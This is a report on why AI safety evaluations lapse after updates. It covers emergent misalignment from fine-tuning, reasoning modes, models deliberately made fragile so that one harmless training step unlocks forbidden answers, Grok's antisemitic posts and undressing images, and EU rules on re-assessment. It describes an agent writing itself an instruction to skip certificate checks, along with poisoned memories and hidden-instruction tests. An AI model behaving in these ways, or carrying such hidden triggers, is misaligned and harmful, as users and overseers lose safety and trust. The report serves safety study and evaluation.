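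Even reading the training data may not reveal that it could make a model misaligned. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too.

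Most of these datasets are at least partly artificial. When researchers trained models on incorrect answers written by people, the models became broadly misaligned, but the misalignment was closely associated with incoherence. Betley and colleagues also concede that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. The bank therefore has no particular reason to expect a 20% rate after training on ordinary emails, but it still has reason to test more than how the chatbot handles emails.

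### Training models to reason

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found that these models were less safe than the ones they were compared with, even though reasoning might give a model time to consider whether to refuse. Not all of the comparisons isolate reasoning as the cause.

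The cleanest comparison involved no new training. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a switch that turns reasoning on or off without changing the weights. The table gives the share of final answers to harmful requests that were unsafe.

| Qwen3 model, billions of weights | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 | 18.3% | 20.0% |

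For the largest model, the difference was not quite statistically significant. Even so, a safety test run with the switch off does not cover the model with the switch on, because the switch is part of the configuration.

Latif and colleagues also tested versions of OLMo 3, an open model, from successive stages of its training. On AILuminate, a public set of hazardous requests, the version for ordinary chat gave 4.8% unsafe answers after its first round of fine-tuning and 9.8% after its last. The reasoning version's rate rose from 13.8% to 15.3%. On a second set, SORRY-Bench, the two versions changed by about one point each, in opposite directions. The final versions were all much safer than the model before any fine-tuning, but later training had undone some of the earlier gain on AILuminate. The reasoning version was less safe than the chat version throughout, but its training data and objectives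 also differed, so reasoning may not be the cause.

The third comparison is between Qwen2.5-3B and VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model developed from it. When the researchers judged whole responses, including the visible reasoning, 10.5% of Qwen2.5-3B's were unsafe, compared with 15.4% of VibeThinker's. VibeThinker's developers had combined many training techniques, so this comparison also cannot show which of them caused the increase.

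### Why outside tests cannot vouch for the next update

The models that Qi, Betley and their colleagues fine-tuned had at first done well on the same tests that later revealed the damage. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proves that no *black-box evaluation* of the original model, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs, can in general predict such damage.

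Their definitions start from a list of forbidden pairs, each made up of a question x and an answer y that the model must not give to it. A model f is aligned if f(x) ≠ y for every pair on the list. It is *robustly* aligned for some update data if it stays aligned after one training step on those data, whatever the size of the step. In a training step, each weight moves in the direction that reduces the error on the data:

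new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error

The gradient measures how quickly the error grows as each weight increases. According to the theorem, an aligned model need not be robustly aligned, and no black-box evaluation can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited questions. The theorem holds for any list and any update data under mild technical conditions.

The reason is that different weights can produce exactly the same answers. Take a model with only two weights:

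output = w₂ × w₁ × x

In model A, both weights are 1. In model B, w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. Since w₁ × w₂ is 1 in both models, they return any input x unchanged and give the same answer to every question. A developer then trains each model on one example, with input 1 and target output 2, using the error ½(output − 2)². Both models output 1, which is one too low, so a training step of size 0.1 adds 0.1 × w₂ to the first weight and 0.1 × w₁ to the second.

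| | New w₁ | New w₂ | New output for x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1 | 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1 | 1.21 |
| Model B | 10 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 10.01 | 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.1 | about 11.01 |

Model A has moved a little towards 2, and model B has shot far past it. If the developer had forbidden any output above 5 for x = 1, both models would have passed before the update and only A would pass after it. For any two weights whose product is 1, the output after this step is

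1.01 + 0.1 × (w₁² + w₂²)

An outside test reveals only the product of the weights, but the effect of the update depends on their squares.

The proof uses the same idea on a larger scale. If W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights in two successive layers, one can multiply the first by an invertible table A and the second by its inverse. The two cancel out:

(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁) = W₂W₁

The choice of A changes the model's gradients but not its answers. Bakman and colleagues show that somebody can choose A so that one fine-tuning step on harmless data makes the model give a particular forbidden answer. They also prove that the number of forbidden answers a model can hide this way has no upper limit and can grow in proportion to the number of hidden weights.

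The theorem does not apply to someone who can inspect the weights, or who performs the update and tests again, and either person can tell A from B. The definition of robustness is also strict, because a model has to withstand steps of any size, and a large enough step can ruin a sound model. With a step of 0.001 instead of 0.1, even model B would output only about 1.10.

### Models built to fail after one step

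The proof shows that such models can exist, but not that a working language model can be one. Bakman and colleagues therefore built fragile versions of two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They then trained the originals and the fragile versions for a single step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca.

They measured safety as the share of safe answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, and honesty as the share of correct answers to trivia questions. For privacy, they used facts about invented authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten, so a high score means the model revealed them. Each cell gives the score before and after the step.

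| Model | Safe answers | Correct trivia answers | "Forgotten" facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 97.5% → 97.3% | 58.8% → 58.2% | 0% → 0% |
| Fragile Llama | 95.4% → 8.5% | 54.9% → 6.2% | 0% → 100% |
| Original Mistral | 85.2% → 80.9% | 63.5% → 67.2% | 12.5% → 15.0% |
| Fragile Mistral | 94.8% → 4.4% | 61.4% → 12.6% | 0% → 100% |

Before the fine-tuning step, the fragile version of Mistral scored better than the original on both safety and privacy, so a customer relying on those scores would have chosen the fragile version.

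Whether the models collapsed depended on the update. Other examples from Alpaca also caused the collapse, and examples from Dolly did in most cases. School maths problems hardly caused it. After a step on those, 92.3% of the fragile Llama's answers were still safe, and it revealed none of the forgotten facts. With the smallest step size the researchers tried, the fragile models either did badly from the start or did not collapse.

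The researchers do not claim that ordinary training produces such models, and their results do not show how often it might. The original models barely changed after one training step. This does not contradict the losses Qi and colleagues found, because those came after a full pass through a dataset. A company that downloads a model from a supplier it does not trust has more reason to worry about a hidden trigger than one that fine-tunes a well-known model.

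Unlike the models in the proof, the fragile language models in the experiment did not give exactly the same answers as the originals, so a thorough enough test might have detected them. Bakman and colleagues reply that the builder of a fragile model could train it to pass any fixed test. Their models passed AdvBench, which they had kept out of the training data, and this suggests that questions that expose a fragile model would be hard to find.

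### Testing again after each fine-tune

The obvious response is to test every fine-tuned model before anyone uses it. Such a test supports claims about that version on the kinds of questions it contains, and it lapses at the next update. Somebody has to pay for a new round of answers and grading each time, whichever company is legally responsible for the model.

Some researchers also test models during training. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), they asked each saved version of a model 72 questions, once each, and labelled the version dangerous if more than 6% of the usable answers were misaligned. If all 72 answers are usable, that means at least five misaligned answers. This test takes little compute but is imprecise. A model that gives misaligned answers 8% of the time, roughly the level at which the researchers consider the problem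 noticeable, would be labelled dangerous in only about 69% of such tests. Collecting more answers per question would make the test more reliable but take proportionally more compute.

A single score also does not show what kind of misbehaviour has appeared. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared scores on the eight standard questions with a profile of eight separate behaviours for 104 fine-tuned models. The score correlated strongly (0.84) with how much a model's behaviour had changed overall, but it left 40.5% of the variance in the profiles unexplained. A longer set of 56 questions still left 35.8% unexplained. The profiles differed most among the 86 models with low or moderate scores. Two models that both give 5% misaligned answers may therefore need quite different repairs.

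A fine-tuned model may misbehave only when a question resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When they asked the model how to make money quickly, it gave no misaligned answers. When they asked how to do so in the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 8.7% for a user bored on a fishing trip and zero for one bored on a road trip.

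Format can have the same effect as subject matter. The team trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations. Under 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the figure rose to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to write each answer as Python code.

To catch such behaviour, testers have to know what data the model was trained on and write questions that resemble it. The bank could write its safety questions as customer emails. An outside evaluator who has not seen the training data would have to guess what the questions should look like.

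### Repairing a fine-tuned model

The simplest repair is to add good examples to the bad ones, but in the mixture experiments this mostly hid the problem from the standard test. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but a quarter of its answers were misaligned with the coding system prompt. These results cast doubt on dilution as a repair, although Betley and colleagues cite a study in which at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure code before emergent misalignment appeared.

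Good examples work better if the model sees them after the harmful ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Its rate of misaligned answers fell almost to zero on the standard questions and to 0.41% with the coding system prompt, or roughly ten answers in 2,400. The researchers stress that some misalignment remained. The improvement was still large, but it took more examples than the 6,000 that had caused the misalignment.

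*Inoculation prompting* is a preventive method that Anthropic has used in training its own models. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that requests or excuses the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to adopt it by default. Dubiński and colleagues tried this while training GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When the same instruction appeared in a later test, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Training the model on its own answers instead of another model's reduced this to 11.6%. This change also helped a DeepSeek model a great deal, but it hardly helped a Qwen model.

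Developers can also adjust a model's internal signals while it answers, without changing its weights, which researchers call steering. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the share of Llama-3.3-70B's misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Two forms of steering towards honesty lowered it to 24.2% and 20.8%. On a separate honesty test, the steered model scored 79.4% and 74.6%, compared with 56.3% for the original. A developer who measured only honesty would have thought the repair had fully worked, although at least a fifth of the model's answers to other questions were still misaligned.

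Latif and colleagues tried to repair VibeThinker-3B with a method they call ESPG. It makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, has a larger model grade their answers, and moves the weights towards the copies that did best. A penalty keeps the weights close to where they started. Answers score higher for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, a drop of 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.6). Accuracy on 200 maths problems fell by one problem, from 93.0% to 92.5%.

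ESPG needed only 30 training prompts, but the larger model had to grade 90,000 answers. The evidence for it is also preliminary. The researchers report a single training run, and the same model graded the answers in both training and the final test. They had checked earlier trial versions on the test prompts, and they did not properly measure whether the repaired model refuses harmless requests more often.

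None of these repairs is guaranteed to work, and one in ten of VibeThinker's responses to harmful requests was still unsafe. Bakman and colleagues note that researchers have also tried to make safeguards survive later fine-tuning, but that others then found ways around those defences.

### Limiting how far the weights may move

By restricting an update, a developer can guarantee that the model keeps a required level of performance. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate a region around the current weights in which the model provably meets that level. If an update would take the weights outside the region, the developer moves them back to the nearest point inside it. The guarantee depends only on the final weights, so it holds for any training data and method. The method is in effect a bridging argument with a mathematical proof, and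 the researchers suggest using it for medical updates of the kind the FDA approves in advance.

In the simplest version, every weight gets a lower and an upper limit. The developer calculates the range of outputs the first layer could produce with any weights inside those limits, then feeds that range into the next layer, and so on through the last layer. This takes at most about four times the computation of running the model normally on the same inputs. An optimisation procedure then widens the limits as far as the requirement allows.

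Suppose the output of the two-weight models for x = 1 must stay below 1.25. For model A, the developer can keep both weights between 0.9 and 1.1, because their product is then at most 1.21. The training step described earlier takes both weights to 1.1, so it can go ahead unchanged. For model B, the developer could keep w₁ between 9.9 and 10.1 and w₂ between 0.08 and 0.12, which also limits the product to about 1.21. The step would have raised w₂ to 1.1, so the developer limits w₂ to 0.12, and the output is about 1.20 instead of 11.01. The developer has to know the weights to set these limits, and cannot learn them from a black-box evaluation.

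The developer also has to allow for having tested a limited number of cases. For a score between 0 and 1, N independent test cases and a permitted risk of error β, the safety allowance is

√(ln(1/β) ÷ 2N)

With 1,000 cases and a 5% risk, that comes to 0.039. To promise 90% accuracy on new cases, the developer must therefore show that every model in the region scores at least 93.9% on the test cases.

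The main drawback is reduced flexibility. A region that contains only the current weights is safe but rules out any update, and the guarantee does not cover whether the model will learn its new task. In deep or wide networks, the calculated output ranges become much wider than the range of possible outputs, so the limits on weight updates have to be tighter. The early layers are restricted most and may end up frozen.

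Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on recognising handwritten digits and small photographs, and on classifying hate speech and product reviews. In the photograph experiment, they updated only the last layer after the first task. They argue that the method could in principle apply to models of any size, but acknowledge that getting useful guarantees for large models requires careful design.

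A chatbot's safety is also harder to specify than a classifier's accuracy. The guarantee covers an average score on inputs drawn from the same source as the test cases, so a certificate based on plainly worded requests would not cover requests that people reword to get harmful answers. Latif and colleagues found that VibeThinker-3B complied with 58.8% of harmful requests under the most effective rewording they tried.

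## Grok: new instructions and features around a deployed model

A limit on the weights gives no protection when an operator rewrites a model's instructions, connects it to a search engine or gives it a new function.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, caused two scandals after changes of this kind. Users of X, the social network that xAI owned in 2025, can type "@grok" in a post to get a public reply from Grok. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic material after a change to its instructions. Around the turn of 2026, people used its image-editing feature to make sexualised pictures of real women and children.

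### The instructions of July 2025

PolitiFact reports that two months earlier Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted and denied the Holocaust. xAI blamed the Holocaust denial on an unauthorised modification. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, American lawmakers recalled that xAI had promised checks to stop anyone changing Grok's prompts without review.

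xAI made two more changes in early July. First, it edited the system prompt. According to Fortune (2025), the new prompt instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect views if it could substantiate them. Then, at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that runs before the model, and this code added a set of instructions that xAI had already retired.

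The next day Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and sexually assaulting him, according to Jewish Insider. xAI switched Grok off on X at 3:13 pm, about 16 hours after the update.

xAI's engineers then ran *ablations*, experiments in which they removed parts of the instructions to find out which ones mattered. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) lists the three lines they blamed. One told Grok to tell it like it is, without fear of offending politically correct people. Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, Grok therefore produced more of it.

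Ablation was the right method, because comparing Grok before and after that weekend would have mixed the effects of the new system prompt with those of the retired instructions. But xAI's statement gives no rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much each line contributed or whether the edited system prompt made the problem worse.

### What xAI said about its tests

The website *groks instructies* reproduces xAI's whole statement, which also describes the company's usual procedure. xAI says it first tests a new model on its own for "raw intelligence and general hygiene". It then connects the model to Grok's functions on X and tests the whole system, including the system prompt and tools, against the range of people who use X.

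xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, added in a letter to members of Congress that the company runs extensive evaluations before any update. Neither the statement nor the letter describes a test of the 7 July change. The senators' task force had asked whether xAI followed a different process for the May and July updates, and whether its tests had shown any warning signs.

Lim also wrote that xAI had not changed the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, and blamed the "integration layer" between Grok and X. Musk seemed less sure that the fault lay outside the model. According to News From The States, he posted that his team had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The members of Congress had also asked why people should not conclude that the posts reflected patterns in Grok's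 weights.

These explanations are compatible. The same weights had behaved better under other instructions, and xAI reports that its other services using Grok models were unaffected, so the added lines probably set off the posts. But a few lines about tone would not make every model praise Hitler. Running other models with the same instructions and threads would help show how much Grok's weights contributed.

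xAI deleted the retired instructions and simulated the posts and threads that had set off the bad answers, which amounts to a regression test. It also added monitoring and further steps before release, and published the new system prompt. A published prompt is useful to outsiders only if it is the complete text that the model receives, and on 7 July the extra instructions entered through other code. A simple program could compare the full text that reaches the model with the approved version and block a release if they differ. It would have caught this change without anyone having to predict how Grok would behave.

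### What Grok 4 found on the web

On 9 July, the day after the posts, Musk announced a new model, Grok 4, which could search the web. When users asked it about itself, its searches turned up the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI responded by changing the instructions again. Willison (2025) quotes an added instruction not to trust third-party sources on the web and X about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences.

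Grok 4 also looked up Musk's opinions before answering some contentious political questions, although its system prompt did not tell it to. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that the model did not do this when asked about the best type of mango. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's own analysis.

Testers could not have seen either fault with the search tool switched off. A web-connected model can also get different search results each time, so even a test with search could miss a later fault. Such a test would have missed the first fault if xAI had run it before 8 July, because the meme did not exist yet.

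### Image editing in the winter of 2025–26

Anyone could give Grok a photo and a short prompt and have it undress the person shown. Common Sense Media (2026) traces such images made with @grok to the summer of 2025, but their number rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

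A separate study by AI Forensics, a research group, covered the week from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of these people appeared to be women. These percentages do not measure how many people were harmed, because "minimal attire" can include pictures that people requested of themselves.

No pre-release test results for image editing appear to be public. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. It covers whether X updated its risk assessments before making significant changes to the service, according to Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission opened its own case two weeks later. That case concerns, among other things, whether X submitted a risk assessment of Grok's functions before deploying them, according to Nairametrics' *EU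 launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). These open investigations do not establish that X failed to do either.

The requests to Grok were simple, and testers could have found the problem by uploading a few photos of clothed people and asking Grok to undress them. This weakens one defence, which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) quotes, that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal and that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts may occasionally get round this.

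X restricted the function on 8 January. SigmaLive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA* reports that X also limited some of Grok's functions to paying subscribers, and that the Commission's spokesman dismissed this step by saying that child abuse material is not a premium privilege. Charging for a function changes who can use it but not what it does.

On 14 January X announced technical measures. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, these were to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, and to block new images of real people in such clothing in some jurisdictions. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the measures but continued its investigation.

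The new limits reportedly applied to Grok's public posts but not to the Grok Assistant, another way of using the same chatbot on X. Taylor Wessing cites reports that on the morning of 15 January people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate pictures of real people in swimwear. A test of the public account alone would have suggested that the fix had worked.

*UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, October 2026) reported that Ofcom's case was entering its decision phase, and that Reuters had tested Grok and found it still made sexualised images.

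xAI has also described its monitoring after release. In a letter to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman, Fernández (2026), an xAI executive, writes that the company sent over 135,000 reports to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation in 2025, and over 127,000 in 2026 by 22 April. That is about three times as many per day. The rise could come from more abuse, better detection or both, so it says little about whether Grok has become safer. Monitoring of this kind also begins only after somebody has made the request.

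### Experiments with the weights held fixed

The Grok episodes were not experiments, and in the second one xAI may have changed several parts of the system at once. Two of the fine-tuning studies included controlled comparisons that kept the model the same and varied one thing around it. One switched reasoning on and off, and the other added a system prompt that asked for Python code. The models gave more bad answers with reasoning on in the first study and with the system prompt in the second.

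The New York Times put the same political questions to Grok after successive updates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July 2025, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. For example, after xAI told it to be politically incorrect, Grok began to associate the left with more political violence since 2016. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

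According to The Decoder, most of the movement came from edits to the prompt. But Musk had announced Grok 4 two days before the last comparison, so a change of model may explain part of it. The test also measured political slant, not safety.

Memory can affect a system for longer than a single prompt, because the system carries stored text into later tasks. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) review AI systems that revise their own instructions, memories and tools in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*. They cite research in which harmless accumulated experience weakened a system's safety, and other research in which poisoned memories redirected a system's later actions.

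In an experiment by Roesner and Kohno, one AI agent improved another by rewriting its instructions. Some of the practice tasks used websites with self-signed certificates, which fail the usual check that a program is connected to the genuine site. The improving agent added a standing instruction to skip that check. Later versions kept the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

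This failure could plausibly occur in other systems, because skipping the check did help with the practice tasks. But the researchers planted those tasks deliberately, so the experiment shows that a bad instruction can persist and doesn't estimate how often one would arise on its own.

Additions can also make a system safer. *Retrieval*, in which a program looks up documents and adds them to the model's prompt, can supply current facts that the weights lack. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) points out that people can inspect and check the documents behind an answer, but not facts stored in weights. It also warns that an outdated or poisoned document can produce a wrong answer that looks well supported because it has citations. Whether retrieval helps therefore depends on the documents as well as the model, so a test with one collection of documents does not cover another.

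### Testing a model and testing a system

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, describes the model as the core engine and the system as the complete product built around it, including its documents, filters, tools and instructions. The same weakness can cause different failures in each. A model that makes things up may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot built on it may invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to payments may issue the wrong refund.

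Model tests are still useful because they are cheaper and easier to compare than tests of whole systems, and one good test of a model informs everyone who builds on it. Singapore AISI concedes that results for whole systems are hard to compare because they depend so much on the setting. But a model test covers a configuration that few people use, so applying its results to a product requires an argument that they still hold with everything the product adds.

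xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) illustrates a stage in between. xAI tested the underlying model with single-message jailbreaks, to find out whether it would answer requests it had previously refused. It also used two public test suites in which the model has tools. AgentHarm asks it to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud, and AgentDojo hides hostile instructions in the material it works with. These tests cover some effects of tools, but they use simulated tasks and so cannot replace a test of Grok on X. Outside evaluators received an early version of the model, and applying their results to the released version requires one more bridging argument.

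Singapore AISI advises testers to access the system the same way its users do and to reproduce all of the system's relevant parts. The table applies this advice to Grok.

| Part of the system | What the test has to reproduce | What a narrower test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The full text that reaches the model | The retired lines added on 7 July |
| Tools | The real tools, or faithful copies of their output | The meme that Grok 4 found on the web |
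| Conversation and memory | Earlier messages and stored information | Extremist threads whose tone Grok copied |
| Filters | Every check on inputs and outputs | A filter that fails, or that blocks harmless posts |
| Ways in | Each app, account and mode | The Grok Assistant, which the January repair reportedly left out |
| Users | Ordinary, careless and malicious requests | A photo with a short request to undress someone |

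Grok's modes matter because each is a separate configuration. Common Sense Media found that Grok still produced harmful content in Kids Mode, including sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas. Parents who trusted the mode's name would have relied on a claim that this test contradicted.

The test must also be isolated from live services so that the agent does not send real messages or payments. But a sealed copy of the web contains no new memes. Testers can refresh the copy regularly, but they still need to monitor the live system.

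A system can perform badly even when each of its parts works well. Many products use a *router*, which sends easy requests to a cheaper model and hard ones to a stronger model. Abbas and colleagues note that a router can be right about most requests and still send the most dangerous ones to the weaker model. They add that a system near the limit of its computing capacity may shorten the conversation it passes to the model or switch off a checking step. A system that passes its tests when demand is low may therefore be missing a safeguard when demand is high, so it should also be tested under heavy load.

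Singapore AISI recommends scoring an agent on its steps as well as its final result, and comparing what it did with what it claims to have done. Some failures should be unacceptable whatever the average score. Abbas and colleagues similarly propose capping the probability of each severe failure instead of averaging serious failures with trivial ones. Checking that a system meets such a cap takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that an assistant takes an unauthorised action in fewer than one in 1,000 requests, testers need about 3,000 representative requests without a failure, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

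### The drift statistic

Few operators can repeat a test of that size after every edit to a prompt. A cheaper first step is to give the old and new versions the same requests and count how many outcomes differ. Abbas and colleagues define the *drift statistic* D between version t of a system and the next one as

D = Pr(gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x))

Here x is a request drawn from those the system receives in use, and gₜ(x) is the type of outcome version t gives it, such as answering, refusing, passing it to a person or authorising an action. Testers estimate D as the share of requests in a fixed regression set whose outcome differs between the versions.

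Suppose a regression set has 1,000 requests and the old version refuses 100 of them. After an update, the new version answers 12 of those 100 and refuses 12 requests that the old version answered.

| | New version refuses | New version answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Old version answers | 12 | 888 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The refusal rate is 10% before and after, so a report giving only this rate would show no change. But the outcome has changed for 24 of the 1,000 requests, so D is 2.4%. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the refusal rate, but both add to D. If *a* requests out of *n* switch from refusal to answer and *b* switch from answer to refusal, the refusal rate falls by (*a* − *b*)/*n*, while D is (*a* + *b*)/*n*.

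A positive D does not show whether the new version is better or worse. The 12 requests it now answers might be harmless questions that the old version refused by mistake, and the 12 it now refuses might be dangerous, or the reverse might be true. Testers can check by reading those 24 requests, which is far less work than reading all 1,000.

Before blaming the update, testers should also run the old version twice to measure how much the outcomes vary by chance, because language models often choose their words partly at random. If a system refuses a borderline request half the time, two runs of the same version will give different results for it half the time. With 48 such requests in the set, two runs would differ on about 24, which also gives a D of 2.4% even though nobody has changed anything.

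D also misses changes within the same type of outcome. Grok replied to posts on both 7 and 8 July 2025. If the only possible outcomes were "answer" and "refuse", D would have been zero for every post that Grok answered on both days, even where a harmless reply had turned into praise for Hitler. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend scoring the content of the answers too.

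D is also limited by what the regression set contains. If the set has no photos, D cannot measure what a new image-editing function does, and even with photos, the old version would have no comparable outcome. D can also miss rare changes. If an update alters the outcome of one request in 1,000, a random set of 1,000 requests has about a 37% chance of including none of the affected requests. Abbas and colleagues advise testing every update on both a fixed regression set and a fresh set that reflects new kinds of use.

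D weights every changed outcome equally, so an assistant that starts refusing to rewrite a meeting note counts as much as one that starts authorising payments. Small differences between successive versions can also add up, as they can with updates to medical AI, so testers should compare each new version with the fully evaluated one as well as with the previous one.

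## Rules on when a changed AI model must be evaluated again

An operator that finds its AI system behaving differently after an update can often choose whether to repeat the full evaluation. Two laws limit that choice. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after certain changes to systems it classes as high-risk, and California's SB 53 requires developers to report on "substantially modified" frontier models (the most advanced general models). Twelve AI companies have also published their own rules.

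### When a change counts as substantial

Under EU rules, high-risk AI systems include safety components of products such as medical devices, and systems for listed purposes in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, the *provider*, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

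*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The new assessment is required even if only the current user will use the modified system, according to the text in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*.

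The definition depends on a change's effects, not its size. The European Commission's *Recital 128* covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. This is a lower threshold than the definition sets. Recitals explain a law but do not impose duties, so a provider could argue that a possible effect is not enough.

Under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, manufacturers doing a new assessment of a modified product can skip tests of anything the modification does not affect. This saves money, but it relies on a sound analysis of what the change affects. For MCAS, that analysis would have had to include the sensors.

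CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds a function that analyses applicants' videos. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification. Four smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies.
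- It retrains the system on the past twelve months of applications, which may shift accuracy between demographic groups.
- It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one, and accuracy changes significantly.

The third involves no new code or training data, but different people will get interviews.

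Whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system, so the retailer could be responsible for the new assessment. The vendor must then help by supplying documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. The vendor can avoid this duty by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE found no direct duty on the retailer to tell the vendor about the change.

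The rule also applies to one system at a time, which is a weakness when systems depend on each other. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital has one program that scores patients' surgical risk and another that uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first program's maker recalibrates it on more recent patients, as planned in its original assessment. The alarm program may now perform worse because it receives scores unlike those it was tested on, even though neither program has undergone a substantial modification.

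### Changes planned in advance

Because planned changes fall outside the definition, a provider can have future updates assessed at the start, much as the FDA allows for medical devices. Under the Act's explicit rule for systems that continue to learn in use, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that performance must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

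Providers therefore have to choose how many future changes to cover in the first assessment. Covering more takes more work but means fewer updates need another assessment. How much the exemption allows depends on how specifically the plan describes those changes. If an assessor accepted "retraining to improve accuracy" as a description, almost any retraining would be exempt, whatever it did to the system. A plan that names the new data, the test and the largest permitted drop in performance would exempt far fewer changes.

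### Delayed dates and unfinished guidance

None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI used for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change the definition of a substantial modification or the exemption for planned changes.

For a system already on the market by the relevant date, the Act's rules apply only if its design later undergoes "significant changes". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An employer's old hiring system can therefore stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its provider does not significantly change the design. This exemption means companies don't have to reassess every old product at once, but it also gives them a reason not to improve those products.

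Providers also lack official advice on which changes count as substantial modifications. In May 2026, more than three months late, the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems. They cover only which systems are high-risk, according to Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. In June, CERRE reported that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees much of the Act, was still working on guidelines for substantial modification. CERRE wants them to list changes that do and do not qualify. It points to draft guidance on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which defines the term similarly. Under that draft, it matters whether a software update opens new ways to attack a product or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk.

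It is also unclear when testing a new version counts as releasing it. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company that gives some users a new version to compare their reactions, as OpenAI did in April 2025, might be doing research on that version or might already have put a modified system into use. If it has put a modified high-risk system into use, it could have needed a new assessment before the comparison started.

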